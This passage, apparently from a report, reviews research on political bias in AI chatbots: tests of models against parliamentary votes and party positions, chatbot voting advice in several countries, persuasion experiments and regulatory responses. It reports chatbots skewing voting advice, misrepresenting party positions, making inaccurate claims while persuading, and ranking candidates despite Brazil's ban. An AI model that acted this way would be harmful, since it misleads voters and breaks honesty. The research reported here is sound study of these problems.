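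Changing the question can also change the ranking. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, asked five chatbots which future government would do best for Germany and for Saxony-Anhalt on a range of economic and social indicators. SuperGrok, also from xAI, chose the AfD on nearly half of the indicators and relied mainly on the party's own sources. The other four gave very different assessments. SuperGrok predicted that an AfD government would add 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points to economic growth in Saxony-Anhalt up to 2031, while ChatGPT predicted that it would subtract three to seven.

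Fratzscher thinks SuperGrok's bias may be deliberate. Its dependence on one party's material is a fault, but agreement among the other four models doesn't prove them right, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The two tests of xAI's chatbots also point to different party preferences. Grok's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat were closest to the FDP, which has no seats in either parliament, while SuperGrok's forecasts favoured the AfD.

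## Existing models compared with parliamentary votes and party positions

The Saxony-Anhalt test used 38 statements. Parliaments vote on thousands of proposals and record how each party voted, so researchers can put the same proposals to a language model and see which parties' votes its answers match. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did this with 15,765 motions from three countries in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. A motion is a formal proposal from a member of parliament that asks the government to act or states a view.

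| Parliament | Years | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

### Turning votes into a political position

The team kept only the part of each motion that makes the request, because the preamble usually argues for it. Each model had to answer "for" or "against", and could also answer "abstain" on Spanish motions. The models, none of which is current, included six small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The Norwegian model NorskGPT and the Spanish model Águila were tested only on their own country's motions.

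To place the models politically, the team used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right. The other is cultural and runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. A regression then gave each motion a weight, so that a party's weighted votes add up to roughly its expert rating:

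score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v* is +1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. The team checked the formula by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its rating from the others. These predictions recovered 81% to 97% of the variation. The team then entered the models' votes into the same formula.

In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, level with the progressive and centre-left parties. On the cultural scale they scored 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The models were further left in Norway, and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models consistently take centre-left, progressive positions.

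### Who agrees with a model that votes yes?

They also counted how often each model voted the same way as each party. The next table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, grouped by each party's role in parliament.

| Country | Parties | Agreement with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Left-wing and progressive opposition | DENK 77.6%, SP 77.1%, Volt 76.5%, GL-PvdA 76.0%, Party for the Animals 75.9% |
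| Netherlands | Opposition in the centre and on the right | BBB 68.7%, NSC 66.7%, SGP 60.5% |
| Netherlands | Far-right and radical-right opposition | PVV 54.6%, JA21 52.8%, FvD 49.5% |
| Netherlands | Governing coalition until July 2024 | ChristenUnie 52.0%, D66 50.9%, CDA 45.0%, VVD 41.1% |
| Norway | Never in government in these years | Red 72.0%, Greens 69.8%, Socialist Left 63.7% |
| Norway | In government for part of these years | Centre 36.9%, Labour 34.8%, Liberals 34.8%, Progress 31.6%, Christian Democrats 29.4%, Conservatives 23.6% |

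The model agreed slightly more with the far-right PVV than with the socially liberal D66, which is not what one would expect if it were simply left of centre. In Norway it agreed about half as often with Labour, the main centre-left party, as with Red. The parties with low agreement scores have mostly been in government.

A likely reason is that opposition parties propose many motions and support many of one another's, while the governing parties vote most of them down. A model that answers "for" to most proposals will therefore look like an opposition party. The Spanish figures support this explanation. GPT-3.5 and Mistral's small model come from different companies, yet their agreement rates with each of the ten Spanish parties differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is hard to explain unless both gave the same answer to nearly everything. In Norway, Mistral's model roughly reverses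 GPT-4o mini's pattern, agreeing with the Conservatives 67.4% of the time and with Red 36.0%, as expected of a model that mostly answers "against".

The positions on the expert scales have the same weakness. A program that votes for every motion gets *b*₀ plus the sum of all the weights, whatever the motions are about. Programs that vote yes at different rates without regard to content fall, on average, on a straight line through that point. Chen and colleagues report that the models in Spain form a "strikingly linear cluster".

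GPT-4o mini still agreed with the Dutch left-wing opposition over 20 points more often than with the far-right opposition, so some of the lean is probably real. Comparing the models with a simple program that supports every motion would show how much, but the study reports no such baseline. The two OpenAI models rarely changed their votes when the team reworded the voting instruction, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". This rules out sensitivity to particular words, but the models may still tend to support motions regardless of their content.

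### Naming the party behind a motion

In another experiment, the team told the models which party had proposed a motion, naming each party in the parliament in turn and leaving the motion's text unchanged. The table shows how often naming a Dutch party turned a model against a motion. The percentages seem to count only motions the model had supported when no party was named.

| Named party | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 |
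|---|---|---|---|
| GL-PvdA (green and social democratic) | 1.5% | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| D66 (social-liberal) | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| DENK (founded by politicians of Turkish descent) | 15.9% | 3.0% | 44.9% |
| VVD (liberal-conservative) | 25.3% | 10.2% | 14.6% |
| PVV (far right) | 52.7% | 20.7% | 48.7% |

This is the study's best evidence of partisan bias, because a general tendency to say yes cannot explain why the same text loses support under one party's name and keeps it under another's. Chen and colleagues found that right-wing parties lost support most consistently, though not everywhere. In Norway, party names seldom caused GPT-4o mini to switch from supporting a motion to opposing it, and even the right-wing Progress Party's name did so in only 4.2% of cases. Switches from opposition to support were more common, ranging from 9.7% for the Progress Party to 28.1% for the Socialist Left.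 In the Netherlands, Llama 3 switched to opposing motions under DENK's name almost as often as under that of the right-wing PVV.

Some of this could be sensible, since it helps to know who is behind a motion for the government to "review" residence permits. But a model that represents a parliament has to routinely attach party names to proposals, and this experiment suggests that the name may change how the model treats the proposal.

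### Six models write about Swedish politics

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for an essay or a post than to ask it to vote on a motion. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) therefore gave six models writing tasks in Swedish before the parliamentary election of 13 September 2026.

The team took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 proposals with 77 tasks adapted from real chatbot requests, such as writing a speech, a policy brief or an Instagram caption. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one for the proposal and one against it. Between 30 July and 12 August, the team sent 24,717 requests to each model (107 × 77 × 3), or 148,302 across all models.

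Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five classes, from only supportive (+2) through balanced (0) to only opposed (−2). Refusals, 0.9% of the texts, formed a sixth class. The team has not yet finished checking this classification against human judgments. A model's position on an issue is its average score across 77 neutral requests, excluding refusals. Its distance from a party is the average gap between their positions on the 97 issues for which all eight parties' positions were available.

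| Model | Issues with mostly balanced texts | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Distance: Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
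| GPT | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. GPT was almost equally close to the Centre Party, and Grok to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle". The headline of Karlgren's news report on the study, *Forskare* (2026), calls the chatbots Centre Party supporters, which the study did not find.

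The distances are hard to interpret. The voting advice applications allow a party four answers, worth −2, −1, +1 and +2, so no party has a position of 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be at least one point from every party on every issue. If a party fully agreed or disagreed on half the questions and gave milder answers on the rest, the model's distance from it would be 1.5. The party nearest to the model would be the one that gave the mildest answers, whatever its politics. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances may partly measure how firmly the parties answered.

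The models tend to say yes here too. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the law that makes it easier to change one's legal gender. Few politicians support both proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the wording and choice of proposals may have contributed to the lack of opposing texts. A model that tends to write in favour of whatever it is asked about will support proposals from both left and right, so it will seem to be in the middle.

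Grok's departures are more reliable, because all the models received identical requests and any effect of the wording should be similar for each.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Oblige health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make prison sentences possible for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
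| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

Grok moved in the conservative direction each time, which meant opposing one of the two gender proposals and supporting the other. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

All six models could write for either side. Each model opposed a proposal in at least 97% of its texts when asked to, and supported one in 83% to 93% when asked to do that. The positions in the tables are therefore defaults that a user can override in a few words. The requests were also made without any earlier conversations, which may influence the answers a regular user gets.

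### Why one study found a lean and the other a middle

The largest difference is probably between forced votes and free writing. Suppose a model responds to 77 requests about a wealth tax with 40 balanced texts, 25 wholly in favour and 12 wholly against. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), its average position is (25 × 2 − 12 × 2) / 77 = 0.34, a slight lean. If it has to vote, it will probably vote for the tax, and its vote will be recorded the same way as that of a party that has campaigned for the tax for decades. Over thousands of motions, many slight leans in one direction will look like a strong lean in the voting record.

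The subject matter also differs. Parliamentary motions are often narrow requests, such as for a report or an exemption, and parties' responses depend partly on whether they are in government or opposition. The Swedish proposals come from an election campaign, when each party presents its own programme, so they don't have this distortion.

The Swedish study tested much newer models, with different training, but their age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models in the Saxony-Anhalt test also date from 2026, and nearly all leaned left when they had to take sides.

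A position in the centre of one country's party system may be on the left in another's. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test in the United States, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. The same chatbot text about taxes could seem moderate in Sweden but left-wing in the United States.

### Positions and the reasons for them

Votes and distances show only which positions a model supports, and a model can report a party's position correctly while inventing the argument for it. In the Swiss education example, the FDP opposed more federal action because it wanted to leave schools to the cantons. A chatbot that said the party opposed it because pupils already had equal opportunities would report the position correctly but misrepresent the party's philosophy.

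*Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes a University of Zurich study of how models connect reasons to policies. Veri and Gustavo Kreia Umbelino compared 60 models with 190 people who had discussed a political question in one of nine citizens' panels, on subjects such as climate change, migration and planning.

The Deliberative Reason Index compares how much people agree about the considerations behind a question with how much they agree about the policies. For example, the more concerns about flooding two people share, the more similarly they should rank the possible flood policies. The index is high when agreement on reasons goes together with agreement on policies. A high score doesn't require consensus, and the index doesn't measure whose views are right.

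Only four models reproduced the citizens' patterns better than chance in more than 60% of the tests. According to Netzwoche's *Sprachmodelle klingen schlüssig* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 73%, the median was 40%, and 43 models did no better than chance. Many models gave much the same reasons as people but drew different conclusions from them. For example, one model strongly agreed that climate change is a serious problem but preferred milder measures than people who shared that view.

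The human standard was demanding because the researchers started with 24 panels and kept only the nine in which discussion had clearly made the group's reasoning more coherent. Ordinary voters and members of parliament might do badly against it. The four best models in the ranking also date from 2024 and 2025. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) applied the same index to newer models in groups of five, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups showed about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies, and assigning them different personas did not make their discussions develop as human ones do. Having one model play each party in turn may therefore represent a parliament poorly, because the speakers could reason similarly despite their different party labels.

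### The centre, equal agreement and accurate representation

A place in the political centre is not evidence that a model is fair to all parties, although researchers and journalists often treat it that way. An invented parliament with three parties and four issues shows why. "Yes" is the left-wing answer on every issue.

| | Higher top tax rate? | State-owned pharmacies? | More asylum places? | Shorter prison sentences? |
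|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Middle Party | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Right Party | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Chatbot 1 gives two left-wing answers and two right-wing ones, so on a left–right scale it is at the same central point as the Middle Party. But it disagrees with the Middle Party on all four issues and agrees with each of the other two parties on only half of them.

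Chatbot 2 is also in the centre, and it agrees with every party on two issues out of four. A developer who wanted equal agreement would prefer it. Because the Left Party and the Right Party disagree about everything, a chatbot's agreement rates with the two must add up to 100%, so equal agreement means 50% each. Tossing a coin for every answer would also give 50% on average. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, NorskGPT came close to 50% in Norway, with agreement between 45% and 58% for all nine parties, but that doesn't make it a good guide to Norwegian politics.

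Accurate representation is a different target. If a user asks whether the Middle Party wants more asylum places, the correct answer is no, whatever the chatbot would choose. The table contains 12 such facts, one for each combination of party and issue. A chatbot that shared all the Left Party's opinions could state all 12 correctly, while Chatbot 2 could get most of them wrong. None of the Saxony-Anhalt test, the votes on motions and the Swedish distances measures this accuracy.

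*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because it asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups. Among the groups at the extremes, however, the models simulated the far right better than the far left, so a model's own leaning does not reliably predict which parties it will misrepresent.

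### Is distance from a parliament a fault?

A parliament's voting record is a poor standard for a model's political views, because parties choose which motions to propose, often for effect. Louwerse and van Vonno's *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands* describes how Dutch parties and politicians publicise vote results on social media to show where they stand and to criticise their rivals. A party may propose a popular but expensive measure because the government will have to reject it.

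Members also rarely vote as individuals, and a coalition agreement may limit how their parties can vote. Erasmus Magazine's *Showing their colours* compared the parties' votes on higher education but left out motions on budget cuts, because the coalition agreement bound the governing parties and their votes showed little about what each one wanted. A model responding to a single request has an easier task than the parties did, because it doesn't have to balance a budget or keep a coalition partner. If it supports more spending on universities than the government did, that may reflect a political leaning, or only that the request didn't mention the cost.

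A model would sometimes be wrong to agree with a parliament. For example, if a majority passes a motion based on a false claim about vaccines, the model should not follow it.

The lean still matters where it affects what users read, as with the false consensus on school vouchers in the Swiss study. Treating the same proposal differently under two parties' names is also a fault on almost any view of fairness. Developers could test for this with motions from any parliament that publishes them, without deciding where on the political scale a model should be.

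The Swedish data contain eight parties' positions on 97 issues. Researchers could also test accuracy directly by asking each model for all 776 positions and reporting the errors for each party.

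## Chatbots asked how to vote

A mistake about a party's position does the most harm when a voter is about to act on it. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 in the Netherlands said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. A chatbot giving this advice can get the parties' positions wrong, or get them right and still match the voter to the wrong party.

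### Two Dutch parties in more than half of the answers

The Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice on each profile, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). It compared the answers with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting advice applications that do not use AI.

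The chatbots put the far-right PVV or the green and social democratic alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. Across all the chatbots, the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

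Every party had the same number of profiles, so an accurate adviser would have put these two first in about 20% of cases if the test covered ten parties, or 13% if it covered fifteen. Security Management reports that the chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when the profile matched the party. The CDA went on to win 18 of the 150 seats.

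Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side "sucked up all the votes in that corner" of the spectrum. The chatbots seem to have recognised which side a voter was on and named the most prominent party there. But prominence can't fully explain the results, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

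The authority told voters not to rely on chatbots. Van der Burgt also wants chatbots to decline requests for voting advice, just as they decline to help people build improvised weapons.

### Gemini advises 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and the views of real voters. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in the German election of February 2025. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received these numbers, without details such as age or education, and had to name the party each person should vote for.

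For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated how well each party suited each voter:

congruence with party *j* = −Σ *w*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *w*ᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter, and *z*ᵢⱼ is where political scientists place party *j* on it. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a voter's positions are 6 on taxes, 9 on immigration (where 11 means the strictest limits) and 6 on climate, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 3. Party P stands at 5, 8 and 7, and Party Q at 4, 11 and 10. P scores −(2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1) = −10 and Q scores −(2 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 4) = −26, so P is the better match. An adviser that considered only how much the voter cares about limiting immigration might pick Q.

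Gemini's recommendation was as good as the formula's for 68% of the voters. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to 19%. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Gemini recommended The Left to under 2% of voters, compared with 5% for the formula, and recommended the SPD to most of the people whom the formula had matched with The Left.

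Here a Gemini model recommended the AfD to far too many voters, which its own political leaning would not have predicted. In the Saxony-Anhalt test, every model except Grok agreed with the AfD on less than half of the available points. Atkinson and Saproza can't identify the cause, but they suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do.

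Despite these errors, just over half of the voters would have ended up with a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen, and about 12% with one further away. The average gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Three issues are a narrow basis for a vote, and people also choose parties for their leaders, record or chance of governing. But the result suggests that the people who know least about the parties have the most to gain from even imperfect advice.

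### Six assistants before the Spanish election

In Spain, most chatbots avoided recommending a party. Researchers from the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights tested six assistants before the general election of 29 November 2026. They wrote 61 questions about the public's main concerns, such as which party handles immigration best, and put each one to every assistant in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) gives the results for the 1,464 requests:

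- 10.2% of the answers recommended a party directly.
- 7.7% offered several parties, ranked by what the user might care about.
- 82.2% made no recommendation. They described the parties without favouring any, mentioned no party, or declined to answer.

Grok recommended a party in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%. Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1%, and Google's two AI search tools in less than 3%. Each assistant received 244 requests, so Grok and ChatGPT together produced about 134 of the 149 direct recommendations. The Socialists received 23.6% of the mentions in those 149 answers, the left-wing Sumar 16.1%, the conservative People's Party 15.7% and the far-right Vox 10.4%. These shares therefore mostly reflect Grok and ChatGPT rather than AI in general.

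In the first round of the study, in January, ChatGPT recommended a party in over 43% of its answers. That round covered a different set of assistants, including Copilot and Perplexity, according to Ara's *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez*, so the overall totals for the two rounds aren't comparable. ChatGPT was in both, and its rate of recommending a party fell by two thirds, which shows how much a product can change between tests.

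The Spanish and Dutch results are compatible because the chatbots were given different tasks. The Spanish questions contained nothing about the user, so a chatbot that named the best party on housing could only be giving its own judgement or repeating somebody else's. The Dutch profiles contained a voter's views, and the chatbots had to find the party that shared them. A company can sensibly want its chatbot to decline the first task and do the second well.

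### How far a conversation can move a voter

Two studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change political opinions when it tries to. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises both. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model shifted 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The effects exceeded ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic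 drugs, where people presumably had weaker loyalties.

For their *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how much people agreed with a statement after the conversation and compared this with the agreement of a control group that had no such conversation. The next table shows their average result and their estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

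| | Average | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive version made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. Instructions to give facts and evidence made the chatbot more persuasive than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. But when the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

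The false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one large model to invent information, its persuasiveness did not rise significantly. It is more likely that models persuade by giving many reasons and make more mistakes when they have to give more of them. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, in several countries and with several models.

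These experiments can't show how many votes an ordinary chatbot changes. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the participants knew it, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. A shift of a few points on a preference scale also doesn't mean that the same percentage of people would change their vote. But people who ask a chatbot for advice may be more willing to follow it than paid participants who expect an argument. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. BSW, for example, would have entered the Bundestag in 2025 if 5% of voters had asked a chatbot for advice and one in 260 of them had switched to BSW.

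### Brazil's ban on recommendations

The simplest response is to have chatbots refuse to say how to vote. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza, who quote this rule, found that the chatbots they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed.

Brazil legally requires AI systems to refuse to give voting advice for its October 2026 election. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued in March by the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, the country's electoral court, forbids providers of AI systems to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. It also bans opinions and any direct or indirect favouring of one side.

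A research institute in Rio de Janeiro tested seven chatbots shortly before the rule took effect and again about two months later. It used a new free account for each chatbot and asked each question in a new conversation. The dozen questions included whom to vote for as president and who would be the best governor of five large states. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

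| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **78%** |

Each chatbot was asked so few questions that a single answer moves its score by eight or nine points, so most of the smaller changes mean little. ITS Rio also counted rankings by any criterion, because no court had yet settled how to interpret the rule. A chatbot that declined to name the best candidate but listed the candidates in the order of the latest polls would count as ranking them, so the 78% is not the share of answers that told people how to vote.

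The results still show that by May the ban had not made chatbots stop ranking candidates. The most striking change was in Meta AI, which blocked election questions altogether in March. Meta replaced the underlying model in April, and by May every answer ranked candidates. A refusal policy can evidently disappear with an update. In July the electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, issued *Portaria TSE nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), which regulates the compliance plans that providers must submit.

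As worded, the ban also covers useful answers. An AI system that compared a voter's views with the parties' programmes and listed the closest matches would break it by ranking parties, even if the list was accurate. Even an overview has to list the candidates in some order, and a cautious provider would probably list them alphabetically or at random rather than by seats or poll results.

### Where voters go after a refusal

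A chatbot that refuses to recommend a party does not explicitly favour any of them, but the effect of its refusal depends on what the voter does next. A Dutch voter who follows the chatbot's link to StemWijzer, a voting advice site, probably gets better advice than the chatbot would have given. In a country without such a site, a voter may turn to a partisan website or vote for the most familiar name, which helps parties that are already well known.

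The voter may also ask another chatbot. If Claude and Gemini decline while Grok names a party in four answers out of ten, as in Spain, people who insist on a recommendation will tend to get it from Grok. The companies whose chatbots decline then leave this influence to Grok's developer. A law for all providers would prevent this only if they all obeyed it.

Outside developers can also build a voting adviser on a model whose own chatbot declines to give voting advice. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local parties complained about AI voting aids that contained errors and recommended parties that were not standing. One of these aids, keus.nl, used Claude, and its creator took it offline after the complaints. The interior minister told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against such sites (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister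 van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). The EU's AI Act classes systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review.

A refusal probably harms some voters more than others. Atkinson and Saproza point out that voting advice applications mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. The people who gained most from Gemini's advice are less likely to look for a specialised website, so a chatbot that refuses may leave them with no help. None of these studies followed voters after a refusal, so the size of this harm is unknown. The possible harm is a reason to have the chatbot refuse only to choose for the voter, and still explain what the parties want and link to a reliable matching tool where one exists.

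### An overview of all parties

A chatbot can set out every party's position instead of choosing a party. *An AI-Powered Audit*, by the Berlin-based organisation Democracy Reporting International, tested whether models give this kind of answer. It put contentious political, social and economic questions to ChatGPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama and the small open model Falcon 7B in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian. Other language models scored how well the answers represented different perspectives, and people then reviewed the scores.

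Several of the models gave a wide range of views without being asked to. Serbian answers had the highest average score, but the differences between languages were not significant. The models scored highest on questions about gender and lowest on the role of the state, especially its use of force and its part in the economy. The low scores on the state are a weakness for voting advice, because taxes, public spending and policing are among the main subjects parties compete on.

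The audit is encouraging about the models' willingness to present several sides, but it is limited evidence about elections. The models are old, and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the automatic scores for diversity, the quality the audit set out to measure. An answer can also include a range of views without correctly reporting who holds them. For example, ChatGPT's summary of Swiss education policy covered four parties but was wrong about their agreement.

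Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat before the 2025 German election. To keep it accurate, they had a language model answer from party manifestos. The chatbot tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover a topic. It attributes each claim to the party instead of presenting it as fact, and users can have it check a claim against the internet. Schimpf concedes that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer.

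An accurate overview of party positions can still be long. Twenty-seven parties stood in the 2025 Dutch election, so a voter who cares about three issues would have to compare 81 positions. Overviews work best when a voter asks about one issue or has already narrowed the choice to a few parties. A voter who doesn't know where to start needs some form of matching.

### Matching without letting the chatbot choose

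The Dutch and German tests show that current chatbots match voters to parties poorly, and a Hungarian test in 2026 suggests the same. The civil liberties organisation Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs corresponding to party positions and asked for voting advice or a percentage match with each party. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concludes that neither chatbot gave reliable guidance.

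A chatbot could leave the matching of voters to parties to a voting advice application, which already has positions from the parties and a published formula. The chatbot would explain the questions, record the voter's answers and pass them to the formula. Its errors would then be confined to the conversation, where the voter has some chance of noticing them. Anyone could also check the application's result by hand, which isn't possible with a recommendation from Gemini because it comes with no calculation.

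Talking to a chatbot can be valuable in itself. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, says that people who don't understand a statement in the Wahl-O-Mat often click an answer at random. In his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot that explained the terms and to feel better informed afterwards. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more cautious chatbot, for which researchers write all the explanations in advance. This prevents invented answers but limits what voters can ask.

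Voting advice applications use a formula, but their advice is not neutral. Somebody chooses the questions, and the party that comes first depends on how the formula counts neutral answers and issues the user marks as important. These applications may influence votes too, but unlike chatbots they publish their methods, so a party that thinks it has been treated unfairly can show where.

### A voting adviser shaped by parties and citizens

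In Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, the design of a conversational voting adviser starts from who should control it. Their objection to commercial chatbots is that these move the job of informing voters from democratic institutions and parties to private companies, many of them foreign. They propose, but have not built, a separate system with four main features:

1. Public institutions or civil society groups run it, and the model answers by citing and summarising a fixed collection of trusted sources.
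2. It uses Overton pluralism. The reasonable answers come from those sources, which democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a consortium of political parties select and maintain.
3. Parties, citizens with different levels of political knowledge and independent monitoring committees take part in designing and aligning the model.
4. They try to reach a consensus, and a central authority decides if they can't.

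Contributors with different political views would regularly revise the collection and discuss anything ambiguous or disputed. The model could then report these disagreements to users. Such a system would be easier to keep up to date than the Swiss model, which learned party positions from comments up to eight years old.

Peter and Devlin reject adapting the answers to each user's political leaning or letting every party run its own chatbot, because either could create echo chambers. Training with human feedback tends to make a model's answers less varied. This is a common criticism of alignment, but they see it as an advantage in a voting adviser, where it could help ensure that two people who ask the same question get the same answer. They note that the method is expensive and may be affordable only for richer democracies.

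The proposal is a better answer to the question of who decides than a company's private policy, because parties and citizens could see the sources and object to them. But it gives the parties in the consortium an interest in keeping competitors out. Seeking consensus could also weaken the answers. Peter and Devlin suggest that the model might weight its output by how far the parties agree. This would give less room to a position that only one party holds, though a voter may be looking for such a position.

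The Dutch minister said the government had stayed out of voting advice applications because it should remain neutral in debates about elections, though he was examining whether it should now help ensure they are reliable. A central authority that settles disputes between parties would need to be independent enough to rule against the government. The Wahl-O-Mat shows that a public agency can run a voting advice application and include every party on the ballot, so a new party does not need its rivals' consent to appear.

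## Switzerland's national model and its charter of values

Switzerland has a language model built by public institutions, but the country's political parties had no part in shaping the model's answers. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The name is Latin for "open", and the developers publish the models with the training data, the code and the principles meant to guide the answers.

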